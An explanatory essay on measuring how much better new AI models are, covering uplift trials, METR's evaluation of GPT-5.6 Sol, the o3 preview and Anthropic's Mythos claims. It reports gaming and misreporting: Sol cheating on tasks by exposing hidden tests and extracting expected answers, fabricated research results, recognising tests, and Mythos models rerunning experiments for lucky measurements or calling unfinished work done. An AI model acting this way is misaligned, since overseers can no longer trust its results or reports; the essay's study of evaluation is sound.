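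The speed-up refers to people's working time, not the script's running time. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, while the Fable 5 group got it to 20 minutes in 4.4 hours and to 17 by the end. The Fable 5 group's final script would take 15% less time to run, but the group would have reached the 20-minute mark 1.8 times as fast. The two figures would differ because the last few minutes are the hardest to remove. For the same reason, the speed-up might be different if METR compared the groups after two hours instead of eight.

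The same two models look very different on other measures:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena text rating | 1,503 | 1,504 |
| Remote Labor Index, projects completed | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| METR's pilot, active hours to reach the same result | 8 | 4.4 |

The Remote Labor Index overstates the difference, because Fable 5 had a better scaffold and a larger budget. The pilot and Arena results can both be right, because someone who spends the day making training code faster would notice the change from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 within a few hours, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and short explanations would hardly notice it. By Arena's price list, Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.6.

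The pilot's design gives the most direct answer of any method so far to the question of how much better a new model is. Both groups have the same task and the same amount of time. The study names the older model and tests it alongside the new one, so nobody has to remember how well it worked. Random assignment keeps enthusiasts from all choosing the new model. The result is in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the test. Participants' expectations can still affect how they work unless the researchers hide the models' names from them.

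The evidence from METR's pilot is much weaker than its design. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies, and the pilot covers one task, which a program can score exactly. The speed-up would probably be smaller for deciding which experiment to run or writing up the results. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* warns that any trial of this kind may overstate the gain, because it needs tasks that are easy to grade, and developers train their models on such tasks.

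Choosing tasks is also difficult because new models change what people work on. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, programmers spent many hours building simple parts of web pages by hand. The model took over most of this work, and they moved on to other things. A trial with the old tasks would show an enormous gain on work people no longer did, while one with only new tasks might miss the value of having the old ones done.

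Testing each model alone as well helps to explain where a gain comes from. If Fable 5 could speed up the script just as much without help, the person would be adding nothing, and an ordinary benchmark would measure the gain well enough. If people working with the model did much better than the model alone, part of the gain would depend on how well people used it, and no test of the model alone could measure that part.

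### What a trial costs

The proposal's estimated cost is about $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks that each take an engineer with AI an hour. Experts in fields such as AI research or cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. The proposal also recommends having two or three engineers do each task, which would multiply the cost. An engineer can't repeat a task with the second model, because they will have learned how to do it the first time.

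Most of the expense comes from differences in how fast people work. Suppose that about one engineer in six takes at least 1.8 times as long as the typical one. Researchers would then need about 17 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.8 times on a single task. At eight hours each and the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, this would cost about $41,000 for the two models. Detecting a speed-up of 1.2 times would take about 170 people per model and cost about $408,000. A trial of reasonable size can therefore confirm a big improvement but will usually miss a modest one, which is all that many releases bring.

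With 50 varied tasks, researchers could see whether Fable 5's gain was general or came from a few kinds of work. If they used only METR's script, they would learn only how much Fable 5 helps with that script, even with a thousand participants. Each engineer could also use the old model on half of the tasks and the new one on the other half, so that the engineer's own speed affected both models' results equally.

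Trials are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Arena can start collecting votes on a model within days, while a trial needs participants, tasks and weeks of work. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and METR published its pilot on November 30. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

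## Judging a model before the public can use it

People usually want to know how good a model is when its developer announces it, long before anyone could finish a trial like METR's. Sometimes the public can't use the model for weeks or months afterwards, and during that time the only evidence comes from the developer and the few outsiders it has allowed to use the model.

### Who gets access and what they can publish

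Developers do most of the testing themselves. They can test every version of a model with as much computing power as they like, and they choose which results to publish, usually in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. These ratings help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, but they don't measure capability gains well, because a model can improve a great deal without moving to a new category.

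Some developers also invite outside evaluators such as METR, which write their own reports under terms agreed with the developer. METR doesn't promise to cover every important model, and it lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models for which it has no time horizon. A missing outside result therefore doesn't mean that a model did badly.

Government bodies such as Britain's AISI also test some models and decide for themselves how much to reveal, within the limits of their agreements. Selected customers try the model on their own work, and the public mostly learns their opinions from quotes in the developer's announcement.

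### Too little time

A time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspected cheating. With an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and learn how an unfamiliar interface behaves. If a developer grants access only a few days before launch, METR has to leave out some of this work.

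A short test can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence that something is impossible. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a "brief initial testing window", but that doesn't show whether AISI would have completed the jailbreak with more time. Short tests can also miss capabilities. If evaluators can't get a model to do something in a week, its users may still manage it six months later.

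### The preview and the release of o3

Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, comes from an early version. A model can change a lot after such a test, as OpenAI's o3 did.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested both the announced and released versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are much easier for people than for AI models. Epoch AI tested the released version on FrontierMath.

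| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 76% (low compute), 88% (high compute) | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium effort) |
| FrontierMath | over 25%, according to OpenAI | about 10%, according to Epoch AI |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the preview's higher ARC-AGI score took 172 times as much computing as the lower one. Customers never got a model that could use so much computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released version, directly on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

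At medium effort, the released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it answered 37, mostly easier ones, so ARC Prize left that result out of its ranking.

According to ARC Prize, models that reason in a single chain usually score at most about 30%. The o3 preview scored 46 points above that at its cheaper setting, and the released model scored 23 points above it at medium effort. People who bought o3 because of the December score got about half the improvement they had read about.

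The FrontierMath comparison is harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that most rival models scored around 2% in December, so o3 looked far ahead of them with either score. But according to a report reposted by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI used a newer version of the test, with 290 problems instead of 180. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) adds that OpenAI used "aggressive" computing settings for its own result. Because the model, the computing and the test all changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the lower score.

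Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI also commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, and Epoch AI admits that it hadn't explained this clearly enough. Readers should have known this when they first saw the 25% score, though it doesn't make the score false.

### One model behind two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and look for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Under the launch settings, the older Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier flags. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points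 out that there were no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 at launch, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

Five per cent of sessions is a small share, but a benchmark can contain far more of the flagged subjects than an average day's work. Suppose that 30 of a test's 100 tasks trigger the classifiers, that the unrestricted model solves 80% of tasks in every subject, and that Opus 4.8 solves 60%:

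| What the tester runs | Score | Gain over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 20 points |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged tasks | 74% | 14 points |
| Fable 5, with flagged tasks left unanswered | 56% | −4 points |

All three scores would be correct. The first best describes what Anthropic has built, and the other two describe what a customer can use. Those two also depend on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a request is flagged, the Claude apps automatically switch to an Opus model for the rest of the conversation. Software that calls Fable through Anthropic's programming interface gets no answer to a flagged request unless its developer has set up a fallback. The classifiers also check the files and web pages the model opens, so they can interrupt a long task.

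Anthropic has kept changing this arrangement. It updated the biology classifier in August, and Opus 5 now answers the flagged biology requests, so a biology score from June may no longer apply to Fable 5.

For a few days after launch, a safeguard in Fable 5 could deliberately weaken its answers to people who asked for help building advanced AI, without telling them. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the affected requests as suspected distillation and reports that researchers objected because hidden weakening could distort evaluations. A tester could have blamed a low score for AI research on the model's ability rather than the safeguard. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

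### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When OpenAI invited METR to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it avoided the problem that arose with o3 by providing the final checkpoint. It also provided a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR (2026) also received updated answers to a questionnaire about risks and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

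A guide like that is useful because outsiders don't yet know how to get the best from a new model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had done far better in OpenAI's scaffold than in another. Users also have months to learn how to work with an older model, so a hurried test of its successor can make the gain look too small. The preview of o3 made the gain look too large, because OpenAI used more computing for it than customers would ever get.

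METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, but Sol kept cheating. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by R&D World, also mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

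METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding attempts that involved cheating left no results for several of the long tasks, and those tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon.

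The choice of rule also affects how large the gain looks. METR has no estimate for GPT-5.5, so Sol has to be compared with GPT-5.4, which came out about four months before Sol's public release. gentic.news gives GPT-5.4's horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. Sol's horizon is twice as long when cheating counts as failure, which is almost exactly what you would expect from METR's doubling time of 131 days. When cheating counts as success, it is more than 20 times as long, which would be over a year and a half of progress at that pace.

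Counting cheating as success is the least defensible choice, since nobody wants work done that way. But counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have given the same model a different horizon. If METR caught most of the cheating, 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate of what Sol could do, though METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

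METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend. That was a sensible judgement about risk but weak evidence about the size of the gain, because OpenAI had supplied the scores, and estimating a model's capability from the trend assumes that the model is close to the trend. Later evidence supports METR's conclusion, since Sol scored slightly below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September.

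METR also saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. As models get better at recognising tests, their results become less reliable for predicting how they will behave in ordinary use.

### Who approves the report

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

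But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish only the parts based on information that had since become public. METR therefore warns readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR still defends the arrangement. Developers can share technical details more freely if they know the details will stay confidential, and METR considers it reasonable for them to check reports for trade secrets. That seems right, since OpenAI is unlikely to have handed over Sol's raw reasoning without such a promise. But readers see only the reports that pass this check. If a developer blocked a conclusion, the public might never learn that an evaluator had reached it. METR is open about its own terms, but that doesn't show what other evaluators have agreed to.

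### Customers with early access

Developers have even more control over what early customers tell the public. Anthropic decided who could try Fable 5 before launch, then published what it called "a selection" of their comments. The partners who tried Claude Mythos Preview were in much the same position. Some early customers also sell products that run on Anthropic's models, so they benefit from good publicity about the model.

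Their reports can still be true. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But Stripe was comparing Fable 5 with people. The gain over Opus 4.8 would be modest if that model could have done the job in two days, but very large if it could not have done it at all.

Other customers used their own tests. Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Hebbia's finance benchmark. IMC, a trading firm, reported that Fable 5 "aced" nearly all of the firm's evaluations, which suggests that IMC will need harder ones to measure the next model.

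### What the US government sees

Governments can run some tests that no company can. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. He was speaking about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI has about 30 staff, a third as many as AISI, and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

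By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It announced the last three on May 5, then deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. The White House also told it to stop communicating with the public. In June, officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

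A new arrangement began with an executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in two steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its ability in cybersecurity.
- The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Nondisclosure rules apply, and the government helps to choose those partners.

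The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement. But later in June, the government used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. PYMNTS reports that the government also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Developers have a reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

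Very little of this is public. In August, officials briefed invited companies on the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Two months later, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it let developers share models with foreign governments. The rules on sharing could affect AISI, one of the few outside bodies that test unreleased American models. In November, the administration refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said officials had asked staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to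 a White House office.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since published questions can end up in a model's training data, but that doesn't explain why it also hides the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

A government review is currently almost no help to someone trying to judge a capability gain. The benchmark covers only cybersecurity. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require them to publish anything. When a model comes out after a review, the public can't tell whether it did poorly on the benchmark or did well and got stronger safeguards.

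### Deeper access than any customer gets

Defenders of pre-release testing can reply that much of this evidence is better than anything available after launch. METR read Sol's raw reasoning and learned about incidents inside OpenAI. Ordinary customers get much less, and Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract Fable's reasoning. Someone who sees only a final answer may not notice that the model looked it up. Safeguards can also hide what a model can do, so an evaluator with an unrestricted version may measure its capability more accurately than any later user.

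Tests before release can also be well controlled. ARC Prize scored the o3 preview on puzzles it keeps private and reported how much computing each result took, and nothing suggests that its scores were wrong for that model. Anthropic asked its scientists to compare molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and Opus models without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time, which would be a lead of about 240 points on Arena's scale, far more than separates this year's best models there. The judges were Anthropic employees and the subject was narrow, but they compared the old and new models directly, which Stripe did not do.

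This reply is convincing for the version that the evaluators tested. They can check whether their results also apply to the released model by repeating a few of the tests on it. ARC Prize tested the released o3 within a week of its launch. It could not match the preview's settings, because the public model did not offer as much computing power, but the low- and medium-effort scores gave people enough reason not to treat the December results as a guide to the product.

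## Claude Mythos Preview, a large claimed gain tested on restricted access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public. Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier, and an especially large gain in cybersecurity. It gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so for two months most people who argued about the leap had never used the model.

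The debate was about Anthropic's claims that its models' general capability had begun to rise faster than before and that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's own index

METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so the size of the gain remained uncertain. Anthropic's evidence for faster progress came from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fitted Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks were internal. Few results link the public and internal data, so a score on Anthropic's scale can't be compared with a public one. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public scale in May, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis based only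 on public figures, puts Opus 4.6 at about 152.5 on Anthropic's chart.

To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record, each at its best setting. It then chose one release as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means a steady pace, and 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest:

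| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio varies so much because a later breakpoint leaves fewer models and less time for the second line. After Opus 4.6 there is only Mythos Preview. Judging the chart by eye, Forecasting AI Futures estimates that the score rose by about eight points between the two, from 153 to 161. Eight points in two months is 48 a year, three times the old pace. (That is well short of 67.4, so either the estimate is off or Anthropic's line passes below Opus 4.6's actual score.)

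If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the eight-point gain would have worked out to 32 points a year, only twice the old pace. If it had counted from February 24, when its staff began using an early version, the new pace would have been almost ten times the old one. With so few models, the ratio depends heavily on when Anthropic chose to announce the model.

Anthropic admits that its error bars are wide, because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The line still bent upwards when Anthropic changed the data and the method, but the size of the bend varied widely. Anthropic also says it does not know whether later models will stay on the steeper line.

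### Ahead of Claude's trend or everyone's?

Anthropic's chart shows only Anthropic's models. Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and compared them with other companies' scores. As the blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos Preview rose above the trend of earlier Claude models but did not show faster progress across the industry. Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models on that scale and was now narrowly ahead.

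Naam's conversion may contain mistakes. Forecasting AI Futures notes that he had a Claude model do it, and that the score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, though most of the others do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the comparison was meaningful. Zvi thinks it is, but that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Those models scored poorly on the index because of particular weaknesses, which Mythos Preview probably shares. If it has caught up despite them, Anthropic's progress really has changed.

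Point Estimate made the conversion in three ways and compared the results with the industry's trend:

| Method | Estimated public score | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on Epoch AI's benchmarks | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with SWE-Bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Direct conversion of Anthropic's scores | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

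On Anthropic's own chart, Point Estimate puts the model five to seven months ahead of the trend. Most of the disagreement comes from where Anthropic started. In Epoch AI's data from September, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, about two months behind the industry trend at its release. If Mythos Preview scored 160.35 two months later, it was about one month ahead of that trend. In that case, Anthropic had made nearly five months' worth of progress in two months, but had raised the best available score by only about a month more than expected. The public could soon buy a model with a similar score, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on April 23 and which scored 161.7.

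Even the one-month lead depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview. Point Estimate dated every other model from its public release but had to use the announcement date for Mythos Preview. By June 9, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, the trend line had reached 162, above all three of Point Estimate's figures.

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the announcement, and Forecasting AI Futures found it back on the old, less steep Claude trend. On Epoch AI's scale it scored 155.9, less than a point above Opus 4.6. Zvi attributes Mythos Preview's higher score to its size. It is larger than any Opus model, and its tokens cost five times as much, so it should score above a trend made up of smaller models. Anthropic had learned how to get value out of a bigger model, which can raise the top score once without making later models improve any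 faster.

### Early versions and tests that were too easy

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a way of using that weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits separately, because a model could improve much more at one than at the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index and compared the new models with the trend since early 2025:

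| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend and probably ahead of GPT-5.5, though the intervals overlap. A month earlier, Point Estimate had instead put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead.

Part of the reason is that testers had used two versions of the model. Britain's AISI first tested an early checkpoint. It has built two simulated company networks, called ranges, that a model must take over through a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the easier one, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed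 in May with results from a newer checkpoint:

| Model | Easier range completed | Harder range completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

People who said in early May that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were right about the early checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners had a newer, stronger one. With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain a rise from three successes to six. The evidence that the newer checkpoint is better comes from its success in the harder range and its results on other benchmarks.

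Counting only completed attempts also makes progress look more sudden than it was. Opus 4.6 never finished the easier range, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and 28 in its best attempt. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22. Zvi quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who points out that counting only the results above a threshold can make any steady improvement look like a jump. Zvi replies that the threshold is sometimes what matters, because taking over a whole network gives an attacker something that getting halfway does not.

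The other reason for the early disagreement is saturation. Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic ran from the older benchmark Cybench, so that test could not show how far ahead it was. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 83.1%, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* called the gain over Opus 4.6 "solid incremental progress".

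But Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions are too vague, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. Measured against 95%, Opus 4.6 fell about 28 points short and Mythos Preview only 12, a larger improvement than Newport's sixteen points suggest. However, Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which nearly halved the gain without any change in Mythos Preview. Much of the seven-month lead in Epoch AI's index comes from newer benchmarks on which the best models had room to improve.

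### How much the budget matters

AISI also measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete reliably, which had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far above that trend, even with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

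AISI's test could not measure how far above the trend Mythos Preview was. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI allowed 100 million tokens on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. But Point Estimate calculates that GPT-5.5's tokens were four to five times cheaper for customers. At equal cost, GPT-5.5 might have beaten the early checkpoint easily.

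AISI's networks were also easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders or security software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had got inside, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### What the partners found

The partners used Mythos Preview mainly to look for vulnerabilities, a task the benchmarks hardly measure. Epoch AI collected their reports, and most were favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of vulnerability. Amazon's cloud business said the model was better than earlier ones. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. But that claim covered several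 models, including some from OpenAI, so it can't show what Mythos Preview added.

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. People who suddenly spend far more on searching will find more vulnerabilities even with an older model, so we can't tell from these records how much of the increase came from the new model and how much from the extra spending.

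Firefox offers a rough way to separate them, because Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 for the same purpose. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when it combined Opus 4.6 with new software for running the search. In April, the search with Mythos Preview produced 271. Wiblin concludes that both the software and the new model made a large difference. He had no figures for Mozilla's monthly spending, so a bigger search may explain some of the increase.

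The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got much more modest results. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than their earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and several AI tools had already searched it. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Curl had also become something like a saturated benchmark, with too few flaws left for a better model's advantage to show.

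AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so the result doesn't show that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview. But a defender can run many cheap searches at once, which reduces an expensive model's advantage.

Epoch AI concludes that the large improvement in writing exploits was real, but that the gain in finding vulnerabilities is unclear. Mythos Preview's clearest practical advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws more accurately. Both save time for the people who check its reports.

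### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's employees had used the model for about six weeks before the announcement. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that closer questioning would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model, but didn't check.

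A larger survey asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. Forecasting AI Futures, citing a later Anthropic document, reports that this was an informal poll on the company's Slack, which 130 people chose to answer. They picked from fixed options, and the question included an example figure that may have influenced them. It also asked them to compare Mythos Preview with having no AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made the same people three times as productive, the new model would have raised their productivity by only about a third.

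Anthropic calculated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the speed of its research, because experiments also need computing power. Doubling the speed would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If every doubling of productivity speeds up research by the same proportion, these figures imply that a fourfold gain would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate is much less reassuring, because he thinks a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. On the same assumption, a gain of between five and six times would be enough to double the pace.

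Some employees also reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

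Outside testers compared Mythos Preview more directly with the old model, Opus 4.6, by giving both a machine learning problem whose solution nobody had published. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers had too little time for a full evaluation, so the result may understate what Mythos Preview could do, but the problem was also unusually easy to check.

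### A decision that rested on daily use

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is roughly that a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, or could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic used to rely on tests to show that its models were well short of this. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, scored too high for those tests to rule out that it had reached the threshold.

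Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because of what its staff saw in their daily work. The company had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The executive responsible for the policy made this judgement after talking to employees. Anthropic admits that outsiders can't easily check the judgement, and that the company was less confident in it than for any earlier model.

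It did publish some examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview had to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. In another, it found more errors in a tutorial it had written, but only after the user insisted that it check. A researcher would have to supervise work like this, even if the final answer was sometimes excellent.

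Examples chosen by the company can't show how often such failures happen. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for failures in a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it was not. These counts make the judgement easier to examine, but they don't measure a gain because Anthropic gave no comparable count for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

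### The sceptics and the replies

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected "hype" and wanted to know under what conditions Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities and how much people had helped. Marcus also recommended the more cautious assessment of Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity.

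In one of Anthropic's most quoted comparisons, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox and Opus 4.6 produced two. When Anthropic turned this into a formal test, it left out some of the browser's normal defences. Nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws, so the number of successes exaggerated the variety of flaws the model could exploit. Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

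AISI's tests are the best evidence against the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims. AISI chose the tasks and conditions, and it found a clear improvement even in the early checkpoint. Anthropic also published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its reports on unfixed vulnerabilities, so it can't alter those reports later without people noticing. Wiblin regards this as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic would lose credibility if the reports turned out to be weak.

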